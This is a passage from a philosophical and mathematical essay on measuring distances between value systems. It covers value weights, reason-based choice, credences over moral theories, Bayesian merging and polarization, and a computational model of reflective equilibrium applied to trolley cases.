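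In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 795 residents of a Dutch municipality. Each resident had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained the choice. The researchers estimated how each resident would rank five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. With p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. With p = ∞, all five values tied. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the compromise from three places to two, but raised the average gap by up to 8%.

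The compromise on interpretation gave stranger results. Each resident's score was 1 if a value was relevant to a policy and 0 if not. With p = 1, every score in the compromise was 0, because no value was relevant to any policy for a majority of residents. With p = ∞, every score was 0.5, because for each value and policy at least one resident had answered 1 and at least one had answered 0. Only compromises with p between these extremes preserved any information about what the residents thought, for example that 45% of them considered leadership relevant to letting the municipality take charge.

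### Learning value systems from data

The rankings in the Dutch study came from a method that Siebert and colleagues developed. It starts with a table showing which values are relevant to which policies, then adjusts the table for each resident to fit her explanations. For example, if she supports energy storage because it encourages cooperation, but the table doesn't link the two, the method adds the link. A value's importance to her is the total number of points she gave to the policies it is relevant to. In one example, a resident gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. Nature is relevant to the first, second, fourth and fifth policies, so it gets 30 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 90. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80, but cooperation ranks higher if her explanations mention it and not leadership.

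The starting table can affect the result. It treats cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so this value starts with 100 points for every resident and falls only if a resident's explanations remove some of its links. This may partly explain why cost-effectiveness came first or tied for first in every compromise.

The method needs the explanations because we cannot separate weights from interpretations using choices alone. If we double Kate's weight on fairness and halve all her fairness scores, every total stays the same. Newer methods, such as the 2026 work on learning the value systems of societies with reinforcement learning, infer weights from people's preferences. If such a method assumed that everyone interprets the values the same way, it would have to attribute the whole disagreement between Kate and Liam to different weights, even though their weights are identical.

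### Shares, ratios and logarithms

Even when two people agree about what the values mean, there are several ways to measure how far apart their weights are. The weights can be *shares* that add up to 1, as in the examples so far. They can also be *ratios*, such as the weight on fairness divided by the weight on freedom, or the logarithms of those ratios. The table compares two steps that are equal in shares.

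| Change in | Fairness from 0.50 to 0.60 | Fairness from 0.89 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| share of fairness | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| fairness ÷ freedom | 0.50 | 90.9 |
| freedom ÷ fairness | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| logarithm of either ratio | 0.41 | 2.50 |

Measured by shares, two steps are equal if they transfer the same part of the total weight. Measured by ratios, they are equal if they change the exchange rate between the values by the same amount, such as how much freedom a person would give up for one unit of fairness. But the result depends on which value is on top. The second step is about 180 times as large as the first by one ratio, and a third as large by the other. Logarithms remove this problem, because turning a ratio upside down only changes the sign of its logarithm. Equal steps then multiply the exchange rate by the same number, so going from 1:1 to 2:1 is as far as going from 2:1 to 4:1.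 Statisticians who study proportions often use log ratios, an approach that John Aitchison developed in the 1980s.

The gap between two people's log ratios also doesn't depend on the units in which each value is scored. Suppose two people divide their weight between fairness and freedom, giving fairness shares of 0.6 and 0.5. If a researcher divides all fairness scores by nine, she must make the weight on fairness nine times as large relative to freedom to leave everyone's verdicts unchanged. The fairness shares become 0.93 and 0.90, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, while the gap in log ratios stays at 0.41. Shares also depend on which values are on the list. If two people have shares of (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) and (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) for fairness, freedom and tradition, removing tradition doubles the gap between their fairness shares but leaves their log ratios of fairness to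 freedom unchanged.

Log ratios are a problem when a weight is close to zero. Measured in shares, going from 0.01 to 0 is a small step. In log ratios, going from 0.01 to 0.001 is a step of 2.3, going on to 0.0001 is another 2.3, and zero is infinitely far away. A common remedy is to replace zero with a small number, but the distance then depends on the number chosen. A person who gives fairness no weight is 6.9 from an even split if the replacement is 0.001, and 13.8 if it is 0.000001.

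Whether shares or log ratios are better coordinates depends on how much the stakes vary. Suppose two people divide their weight between fairness and freedom, and every action scores between −1 and 1 on each value. If one gives fairness a share of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.000001, they will almost always reach the same verdict. Yet log ratios put them 17 times as far apart as people who give it shares of 0.5 and 0.6, who will disagree more often. Shares seem better in that setting. But if some choices involve a million times as much fairness as freedom, the difference between the two tiny shares can change the verdict. Someone who halves a weight every year slows down when measured in shares but keeps moving at the same rate in log ratios, and it isn't obvious which description is right.

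### What motivates a person

A weight of zero is ambiguous for another reason. Someone may ignore fairness because she has rejected it, or because nothing has brought it to mind. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) treats options as points in a space with many dimensions, only some of which affect a person's preferences at a given time. Dietrich and List's later theory splits what a weight combines into the set of properties that currently motivate a person and a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. The person prefers one option to another exactly when the weighing relation ranks the first option's motivating properties above the second's.

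Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, illustrate this with health care that may or may not be available to everyone, and may or may not be cheap for the person choosing. Her weighing relation puts both properties together first, then availability alone, then cheapness alone, then neither. Her preferences depend on what motivates her:

| What motivates her | Her preferences, best first |
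|---|---|
| availability and cheapness | both; available only; cheap only; neither |
| availability | both and available only (tied); cheap only and neither (tied) |
| cheapness | both and cheap only (tied); available only and neither (tied) |
| nothing | all four tied |

Suppose only cheapness motivates a person, and she then begins to care about other people's access too. Her preferences change, but her weighing relation does not. If she later forgets about access and then remembers it, it matters to her as much as it did before. Setting its weight to zero while she had forgotten it would have erased that information. Dietrich and List prove that, under a mild condition on which sets of properties can motivate a person, one weighing relation explains all her preferences exactly when two axioms hold. The first is that she is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties.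 The second is that when a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it does not change.

Under this theory, we could measure the distance between two people by counting the properties that motivate only one of them. This is a metric on sets of properties, but it treats all properties as equally important. If someone motivated only by cheapness also becomes motivated by availability, the distance is 1, and it is also 1 if someone motivated only by availability also becomes motivated by cheapness. Yet the Kemeny distance between the rankings before and after is 4 in the first case, which reverses a pair and breaks two ties, and 2 in the second, which only breaks two ties. We could count availability twice, since Dietrich and List point out that weights of 2 for availability and 1 for cheapness reproduce these preferences. But weights of 100 and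 1 reproduce them equally well, so the preferences don't determine which weights to use.

A complete distance would also have to compare weighing relations. According to Dietrich and List, two people may disagree because different properties motivate them, because they weigh the same properties differently, or both. They think deliberation can change what motivates a person, for example by helping her imagine a war vividly, but leave open whether it can change how she weighs things. If it can't, some disagreements will last as long as people keep all the relevant properties in mind. Suppose Tom ranks cheapness above availability. He and the woman in the example disagree when both properties motivate them, but if they both forget about cheapness, their preferences become identical. A distance between their preferences would then fall to zero, even though they still weigh the two properties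 differently.

Preferences can also change without any reflection. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow the properties that motivate a person's choices to vary from one situation to another. Someone might attend to price in a shop and to animal welfare at a dinner with friends, so her preferences would shift back and forth every week. To find out whether her values are changing, a researcher would need to compare her preferences in the same kind of situation each time.

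However, it may be impossible to tell which properties motivate someone. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model in which only the colour of the cup motivates her predicts the same preference. Swapping the cups may not settle the matter, because Dietrich and List's theory allows a new situation to change what motivates her. Dietrich and List reply to a related worry, that their theory could explain anything, by showing that extra assumptions make it testable. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort options into at most eight levels. Measuring the distance between two people's motivations will also need such assumptions, and different assumptions can give different distances.

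### Strict priorities and absolute constraints

Some people hold that certain acts, such as torture, are wrong whatever the benefits, or that one value always comes before another. Finite weights seem unable to express this, because a large enough gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another.

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) turns a ranking of values into weights by making each weight one more than the sum of all the lower ones, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In one example, civility ranks above timeliness, so civility has weight 2 and timeliness has weight 1. A rule that makes people clean up all the litter they see scores 0.5 for civility and −1 for timeliness, for a weighted total of 0. A rule that covers only litter in their way scores 0.4 and −0.5, for a total of 0.3, so the method chooses the second rule.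 Serramia and colleagues do not intend their ranking as a strict priority. Someone who gave civility strict priority would choose the first rule because it scores higher on civility.

For any finite list of options, a large enough finite weight gives the same choice as strict priority. In this example, any weight above 5 on civility is enough. If every option either has a property or lacks it, and each property counts in its favour, the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 are enough. But if the gains on a value can be as small as we like, no finite weight works for all of them. Giving civility a share of 1 and timeliness a share of 0 doesn't work either, because someone with those weights has no preference between two equally civil rules, while someone with a strict priority would choose the quicker one.

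Another reply is that strict priorities are implausible once risk is involved. They violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is as good as the middle one. If avoiding even a tiny risk of killing an innocent person matters more than any amount of convenience, nobody may drive to a party, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. An absolutist could instead forbid only acts whose risk is above some threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith object that two acts can each be below the threshold while the two together are above it, so each act is permitted but doing both is forbidden. This is a serious problem for absolutism as a moral theory, but some people are absolutists anyway, and a state space for values should be able to represent their values.

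A weighing relation can represent strict priority among properties, which Dietrich and List treat as a special case. It can also represent someone for whom a property counts in favour of some options and against others, such as a person who values pleasure except when it comes from cruelty. It can also represent preferences that no weights fit. In one of their examples, a buyer's weighing relation ranks a car's speed above its size, its size above its environmental friendliness, and its environmental friendliness above its speed, although her preferences among the cars on sale are always transitive. However, a weighing relation only puts combinations of properties in order, so distance must again be measured by counting pairs.

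The remaining option is to keep a list of constraints alongside the weights. This requires deciding how far a person moves when she gives up a constraint. Suppose someone stops giving honesty strict priority but still gives it a thousand times as much weight as her only other value. In most situations, she will act exactly as she did before, but she has moved by one item on the list of constraints, by about 0.001 in shares, and infinitely far in log ratios.

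## Credences over moral theories

Someone who stops treating honesty as an absolute constraint may just be unsure whether a lie is ever right, without having adopted a new view. We can describe her value state by listing her credences in moral theories. She might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being; 0.3 in a Kantian theory, on which some acts are wrong however much good they would do; and 0.1 in contractualism, on which an act is wrong if reasonable people would agree to forbid it.

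A list of credences means something different from a list of weights, although both add up to 1. A person who gives fairness and freedom a weight of 0.5 each may be certain that this is the right balance. Someone who thinks that only one of the two matters, and has no idea which, also assigns 0.5 to each, but as credences.

*Bayesians* hold that a rational person updates her credences by *conditionalisation*. When she learns E, she replaces her credence in each proposition A with her old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E)/P(E). To apply this rule to moral theories, she needs to know how likely E would be if each theory were true. Two people with the same credences in the theories can update differently on E if they disagree about these likelihoods, so a complete value state would have to include the likelihoods too.

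Some people say they are fairly sure that eating meat is wrong, and a state space that allowed only certainty could not represent them. Some philosophers, however, doubt that moral credences make sense. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts assigning intermediate probabilities to moral propositions among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

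### Three ways to compare credences

The *total variation distance* between credences P and Q is the largest gap between them on any proposition:

d(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all propositions A.

For a finite list of theories, the total variation distance between P and Q is the sum of the differences for the theories to which P gives more credence than Q. Suppose the person above moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Her first two credences fall by 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.3. Her credence has changed most in the proposition that either utilitarianism or the Kantian theory is true, which fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Total variation is a metric and ranges from 0 to 1.

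The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)),

where the sum runs over all theories t, and a theory with P(t) = 0 adds nothing. It measures how much worse Q would do than P as a set of forecasts if P were accurate. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P gives some credence to a theory to which Q gives none. Suppose someone divides her credence evenly between utilitarianism and the Kantian theory, then becomes certain of utilitarianism. The divergence of her new credences from her old ones is log 2, or 0.69. If she went from certainty back to an even split, it would be infinite. This matches conditionalisation, which can raise a credence from 0.5 to 1 but can never raise a credence of 0.

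Neither measure takes into account how similar the theories are. The *Wasserstein distance* does, but it needs a distance d(s, t) between every two theories s and t as an input:

W(P, Q) = min Σ π(s, t) d(s, t).

Here π(s, t) is the amount of credence moved from s to t, and the minimum is over all ways of moving credence that turn P into Q. If any two different theories are at distance 1, the result is the total variation distance.

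Suppose Uma is certain of a version of utilitarianism on which well-being consists of pleasure. Victor is certain of a version on which it consists of getting what one wants, and Wanda is certain of a Kantian theory. Suppose also that Victor's theory is 0.1 away from Uma's, and Wanda's is 1 away.

| | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma and Victor | 1 | infinite | 0.1 |
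| Uma and Wanda | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Total variation is 1 in both rows because Uma gives her own theory a credence of 1 and the other two give it 0. To turn her credences into Victor's, we have to move a credence of 1 over a distance of 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. For Wanda it is 1 × 1 = 1. Total variation is at its maximum of 1 even when a philosopher goes from certainty in one version of utilitarianism to certainty in another.

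### Which theories count as one

Total variation depends on how we divide up the theories. Suppose Yara and Zach each give 0.5 to utilitarianism and 0.5 to Kantian ethics, so the distance between them is 0. We then split Kantian ethics into a strict version, which forbids lying even to a murderer, and a lenient one, which allows it. If all of Yara's Kantian credence goes to the strict version and all of Zach's goes to the lenient one, they are 0.5 apart, although neither has changed their mind. Splitting theories never reduces the total variation distance. When theories differ by degrees, such as in how much extra weight they give to helping the worst off, any two people who have settled on different numbers are at distance 1.

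The rule *My Favourite Theory* tells a person to follow whichever moral theory she has most credence in. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. To answer the charge that its advice depends on an arbitrary way of counting theories, they proposed that a person should treat two theories as one if and only if she is certain that she will never face a situation where their prescriptions differ.

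William MacAskill replied with a case about prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Suppose you give it a credence of 0.9 but are unsure how much more such benefits matter, so you divide the 0.9 equally among ten versions. Each version gets 0.09, so utilitarianism, which has your remaining 0.1, becomes your favourite theory. If you should act on your favourite theory, you should do what utilitarianism recommends even if all ten versions of prioritarianism recommend something else.

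Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. He and Torpman had argued that this rule can lead people through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. The second is that the ten versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to count theories, which My Favourite Theory can use.

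That may be an adequate defence of a decision rule, but it doesn't provide the principle needed to define a distance. Gustafsson and Torpman's principle doesn't provide one either, because it depends on which situations each person expects to face. Someone who is certain that no murderer will question her could treat the two Kantian theories as one (if they differ nowhere else), but someone without that certainty could not. The principle also merges theories that give the same verdicts for different reasons, and those reasons can matter later, as they did for Carla and Dan.

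The Wasserstein distance reduces the problem by treating similarity between theories as a matter of degree, so nobody has to decide whether the strict and lenient versions of Kantianism are one theory or two. If the two versions are 0.1 apart, splitting them raises the distance between Yara and Zach from 0 to only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

However, someone has to decide how far apart the theories are. The obvious way is to compare their rankings or utility functions, which brings back the earlier questions about position, scale and which outcomes to include. The answers can change which of two shifts in credence is larger. If Uma moves a fifth of her credence to Wanda's theory, she moves 0.2, and if she converts completely to Victor's, she moves 0.1. But if we put the two versions of utilitarianism 0.3 apart instead of 0.1, converting to Victor's theory moves her 0.3. People with different moral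 views will probably disagree about such numbers. To a Kantian, total and average utilitarianism may seem close, since both aim at as much well-being as possible. A total utilitarian may be appalled that the average version can imply that it is bad to add a happy person who is slightly less happy than everyone else.

### The missing exchange rate

Credences over moral theories do not determine what a person should do, even if she knows all the non-moral facts. Suppose Yara and Zach both give a credence of 0.6 to one theory and 0.4 to another. On the first theory, act X is worth 5 and act Y is worth 4. On the second, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 4. If a unit of value is worth the same on both theories, X is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average and Y is worth 4, so Y is better. But if a unit on the second theory is worth only a quarter of a unit on the first, X is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.25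 × 1 = 3.1 and Y is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 4 = 2.8, so X is better. If Yara compares units the first way and Zach the second, they choose differently, although the distance between them is zero on all three measures.

Moral theories rarely specify how their units of value compare with those of other theories. Gustafsson gives the example of total and average utilitarianism. If we equate a unit of total well-being with a unit of average well-being, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence on most choices, because helping one person in a population of eight billion barely changes the average. He thinks any other conversion rate seems arbitrary and even less plausible.

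*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls this the "easy" problem and surveys several proposed solutions. One is to find two outcomes on which the theories do not conflict and use the difference in value between them as a common unit. Another is to use a value common to both theories, such as pleasure, even if only one of them also includes beauty. Neither works if only happiness matters according to one theory and only virtue according to the other. Scaling each theory by the range or variance of the values it assigns needs no common ground. MacAskill has suggested that acts have absolute amounts of value, as objects have absolute amounts of electric charge.

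The "hard" problem concerns theories that only rank acts, because we can't average a rank with a number. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether such theories are credible. A purely ordinal theory can rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it doesn't imply that the bombing is much worse than the other two. The paper therefore uses a set of utility functions to represent a theory whose cardinal information is incomplete. A state space of this kind would contain credences over sets of functions, which are even harder to compare than single functions.

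My Favourite Theory avoids exchange rates, but Gustafsson now rejects it because of the following case. You give two theories a credence of 0.5 each. You know that a new paper argues strongly for one of them, but not which one, and that reading it will raise your credence in that theory to 0.6. You will then choose between an act worth 5 according to the theory you favour and 1 according to the other, and an act worth 4 according to both. Under My Favourite Theory, you take the first act whichever theory the paper supports. But if either theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, so the expected value of this plan according to that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the second act is worth 4, so following My Favourite Theory is worse according to both theories. Gustafsson shows that variance normalisation and other methods that avoid exchange rates have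 the same problem.

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 to do without theories instead. On her view, a person's credences should be about how valuable each act really is, whichever theory is true. If cr(u(a) = λ) is her credence that act a has value λ, she should choose the act with the highest

Σ cr(u(a) = λ) · λ.

This would also make distances easier to define. For example, a value state could be a set of credences about how bad an hour of a fish's suffering is compared with an hour of a human's. Each hypothesis is then a number, and the gap between two numbers is a natural distance to use in the Wasserstein metric, though the gap would still depend on whether the numbers are expressed as shares or logarithms.

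Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, objects that Carr's method does not remove the need to justify comparisons of value, because that need does not arise only between theories, although he also argues that there is a way to apply the method. Uncertainty about fish suffering raises the problem without any comparison of moral theories. Suppose you think it equally likely that an hour of fish suffering is a tenth as bad as an hour of human suffering and that it is just as bad. If the human hour is the unit, a fish hour is worth 0.55 on average, so you should prevent three fish hours instead of one human hour. If the fish hour is the unit, a human hour is worth either 10 or 1, which is 5.5 on average, so you should prevent the human hour, even though your credences are the same.

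### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about whether Bayesians end up agreeing. It concerns two people, with probabilities P and Q, who conditionalise on the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question their probabilities cover. P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if every proposition with probability 0 according to Q also has probability 0 according to P. If this condition holds, the total variation distance between their updated probabilities shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to P. For both people to be sure of this, the condition must hold in both directions.

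QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a set of online lecture notes, illustrates the theorem with two people who watch the same coin. At first, the sceptic expects about 11% heads and the optimist about 89%, but both allow for any bias. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins, with biases drawn from the sceptic's probabilities. The table compares the average total variation distance with a Wasserstein distance in which the distance between two hypotheses about the coin is the difference between their probabilities of heads. In this example, the Wasserstein distance equals the gap between the two people's forecasts for the next toss.

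| Tosses | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.014 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.0035 |

After 2,000 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by at most half a percentage point, but the total variation distance between their distributions over the coin's bias is still 0.30. This is because both have narrowed down the bias so far that even a tiny difference between their estimates is large compared with their remaining uncertainty.

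If absolute continuity fails, evidence may never bring people's credences together. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and someone who is certain of 75% will always stay at distance 1, because each expects a long-run frequency that the other has ruled out. Kullback-Leibler divergence is useful here because D(P‖Q) is infinite whenever absolute continuity fails, while total variation distance can still be small. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in a proposition are compatible with absolute continuity, but credences of 0.000001 and 0 are not.

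They also argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. A person's probabilities can be absolutely continuous only relative to someone else's, and it is not obvious whose. When there are enough possibilities, everyone has to give some of them a probability of 0. This objection is weaker for a short list of moral theories. If two people agree on how likely any evidence would be if each theory were true, absolute continuity only requires both to give every theory some credence, which rules out only dogmatism.

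Nielsen and Stewart prove a result for the case where the condition holds only in part, which they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. It assumes that any finite body of evidence with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. P is a mixture of two parts. One, with weight δ, is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and the other gives probability 1 to an event to which Q gives probability 0. According to P, the distance shrinks to 0 with probability δ and grows to 1 with probability 1 − δ, so it has no chance of settling at a value in between or fluctuating forever.

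But two people whose total variation distance grows to 1 may still agree in practice. Suppose one person gives a credence of 0.2 to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over all possible biases. Another spreads all her credence evenly, so she gives exact fairness a probability of 0. Here δ = 0.8. If the coin is fair, then as they see more tosses, the first person becomes nearly certain that it is, while the second still gives exact fairness a probability of 0, so the total variation distance approaches 1. But both will forecast the next toss almost identically, and the Wasserstein distance approaches 0. Similarly, in ethics, one person might be certain that a stranger's pain matters exactly as much as her own, while another is sure only that it matters almost exactly as much. Their total variation distance could be 1 even if they never disagreed about what to do.

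### What could count as shared evidence

Two people can watch the same coin, but it is less clear what they could both observe that bears on whether utilitarianism is true. One candidate is people's intuitions about cases, such as most people's intuition that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. To conditionalise on this intuition, a person has to decide how likely it would be if utilitarianism were true and how likely if it were false. The Bayesian rule doesn't supply these likelihoods, and people who disagree about the theories will often disagree about the likelihoods too. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, cites work by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showing that even vanishingly small uncertainty about such likelihoods can leave people with substantial disagreement after infinitely many observations.

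Arguments are a more natural candidate, since they are what philosophers exchange. In Gustafsson's example, a new argument in a published paper changes a person's credences. But in the standard Bayesian model, people already see every logical consequence of their beliefs. They would learn nothing new from a valid argument, so the theorem does not apply directly to the main way people change their moral views.

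Even if ethics has shared evidence, that evidence may not settle which theory is true, in which case the theorem guarantees agreement only about the evidence. Two philosophers could come to agree completely about which intuitions people will report and which arguments will appear in the journals, but still disagree about whether utilitarianism is true. If all possible evidence is as likely under one theory as under another, no amount of it can change the ratio between a person's credences in the two, so someone who starts out thinking one is three times as likely as the other always will. The true theory may also be one that nobody has considered. QuantEcon mentions an agent who considers only two models, both false, and becomes increasingly confident in whichever has the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

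### Growing apart on the same evidence

In the short run, evidence can increase disagreement even when all the conditions for merging hold. Nielsen and Stewart define two ways for this to happen. In *local polarization*, the person with the lower credence in a proposition A becomes less confident in A, and the person with the higher credence becomes more confident. *Global polarization* is an increase in the total variation distance between their credences.

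Local polarization happens exactly when one person thinks the evidence is less likely if A is true than if A is false, and the other, who starts with at least as high a credence in A, thinks it is more likely. Suppose a study finds that people refuse to push the man because of a strong emotional reaction. Two people can both follow Bayes's rule and update on this finding in opposite directions. Someone who sees emotions as a source of moral error might take it to support utilitarianism, while someone who thinks emotions help us see what we owe to each other might take it to count against utilitarianism.

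One kind of polarization can occur without the other. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two experts give probabilities for an election. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and 3 and 4 to the other. The experts then learn that 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first expert, before | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
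| second expert, before | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| first expert, after | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| second expert, after | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

The gap between the experts on which party will win grows from about 0.13 to 0.33. But the total variation distance between them falls from 0.63 to 0.33, because they no longer disagree about candidates 2 and 4. A journalist who asked only about the parties would therefore report that the experts had polarised, even though their forecasts had become closer overall.

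Two people can sometimes know in advance that the next piece of evidence will increase the distance between their credences. Stewart and Nielsen give an example in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that we can apply to two utilitarian and two Kantian theories. Listing the utilitarian theories first, one person's credences are (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) and the other's are (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), so their total variation distance is 0.1. If they learn that the true theory is utilitarian, their credences in the two utilitarian theories become (0.33, 0.67) and (0.5, 0.5), and the distance rises to 0.17. If they learn that it is Kantian, the distance rises to 0.11. The distance would fall to zero if they then learned which theory was true, so an increase at one stage of reflection is weak evidence about how far apart their credences will be when reflection ends.

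Danenberg studies people who have views on several issues, where the positions on each issue can be ordered, for example from liberal to conservative. In his main example, L leans liberal and H leans conservative on both economic and immigration policy. Their credences change when they learn that the right answers to the two questions are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which.

| Proposition | L before | L after | H before | H after |
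|---|---|---|---|---|
| the conservative economic policy is right | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| the conservative immigration policy is right | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| both are right | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| at least one is right | 5/8 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 3/4 |

On each issue separately, L becomes more liberal and H more conservative. But both raise their credence that the conservative is right on every issue and lower their credence that the conservative is right on at least one. The total variation distance doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2.

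Suppose two Bayesians, L and H, polarise, with L moving towards the liberal end and H towards the conservative end. Danenberg proves that how far they can polarise depends on which propositions we require them to diverge on.

- If they only have to diverge on each issue separately, polarization is possible and can last for ever, even with infinitely many signals of the same kind.
- If they must also diverge on joint propositions such as "both are right", it can happen after a single signal but cannot last.
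- If they must diverge on every proposition that favours the conservative side, including "at least one is right", it can never happen.

Polarization can last only if the evidence can never distinguish between at least two possible answers. Danenberg shows that, with two issues and two positions on each, lasting polarization on both issues can only come from evidence like that in the example, which rules out the mixed positions and leaves both consistent ones open. With more positions on each issue, other kinds of evidence can also produce it. He suggests that the public may receive evidence that rules out mixed positions when people come to see those positions as ideologically inconsistent.

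Many arguments in moral philosophy have the same form. For example, an argument that there is no moral difference between eating dogs and eating pigs gives people a reason to reject the view that only one is wrong, but no reason to choose between thinking both acceptable and thinking both wrong. Two people who lean opposite ways on that choice may each become surer of their view. Their views would then be more consistent, but they would disagree more about both dogs and pigs.

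## Judgments and principles in models of reflective equilibrium

Someone who notices that her views about dogs and pigs don't fit together has to change at least one of them. The standard Bayesian model does not allow for this kind of discovery. *Reflective equilibrium* is the best-known account of how she might decide what to change. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way to justify rules of logic, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice. A person starts with judgments, looks for principles that account for them, and adjusts both until they fit.

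Critics have long objected that people could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with very different views. This objection was hard to test while descriptions of the method stayed vague. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model of the method.

### The model

A topic in this model is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's state is a pair (C, T). Her *commitments* C are the sentences she accepts. They can leave questions open and contradict each other indirectly, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* T is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its *content* is everything that follows from it.

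Three things make a state better:

- *account*, which is how closely the theory's content matches her commitments;
- *systematicity*, which is higher when fewer principles have more content;
- *faithfulness*, which is how far she has kept the commitments she started with.

Account and faithfulness both use a weighted Hamming distance. The ordinary Hamming distance counts the places where two lists differ. The weighted version adds up penalties that depend on the kind of difference:

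| How two sets treat a sentence | Account: commitments, then theory's content | Faithfulness: initial, then current commitments |
|---|---|---|
| opposite verdicts | 1 | 1 |
| only the first has a verdict | 1 | 1 |
| only the second has a verdict | 0.3 | 0 |
| same verdict, or none | 0 | 0 |

Account and faithfulness are each 1 − (D/n)², where D is the total penalty and n is the number of sentences, not counting negations. The penalty of 0.3 gives people a reason to accept what their theory implies. Neither distance is a metric, because neither is symmetric. For example, gaining a commitment has no faithfulness penalty, but losing one has a penalty of 1.

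The systematicity of a theory with k principles and m sentences in its content is 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², so any theory with a single principle gets 1. (A theory with no principles gets 0.) The overall score is a weighted sum of the three measures, with weights that add up to 1.

The person first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score. Then she holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score. She alternates until neither step changes anything, and the program breaks ties at random. This process always ends, because there are finitely many states and every change raises the score. The endpoint is a *full equilibrium* if no other state scores higher and her commitments are exactly the content of her theory.

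A complete value state must include the initial commitments as well as the pair (C, T), because faithfulness is measured against those initial commitments. Two people who now accept the same sentences and the same theory can revise them differently if they started with different initial commitments.

### Four sentences about trolleys

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences:

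- *Judge*: A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- *Switch*: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *Bridge*: A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workmen.
- *No Killing*: One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

No Killing implies Judge, Bridge and the negation of Switch. Suppose Rosa starts by accepting Judge, Switch and Bridge, and the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

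If she adopts No Killing as her theory, it contradicts her about Switch, for a penalty of 1, and contains a principle she has not yet accepted, for a penalty of 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. Systematicity is 1, and so is faithfulness, because she hasn't yet changed any commitments. The score is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.942. Her other options are worse:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
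|---|---|---|---|
| No Killing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch and Bridge | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Judge and Switch | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Judge | 0.75 | 1 | 0.863 |
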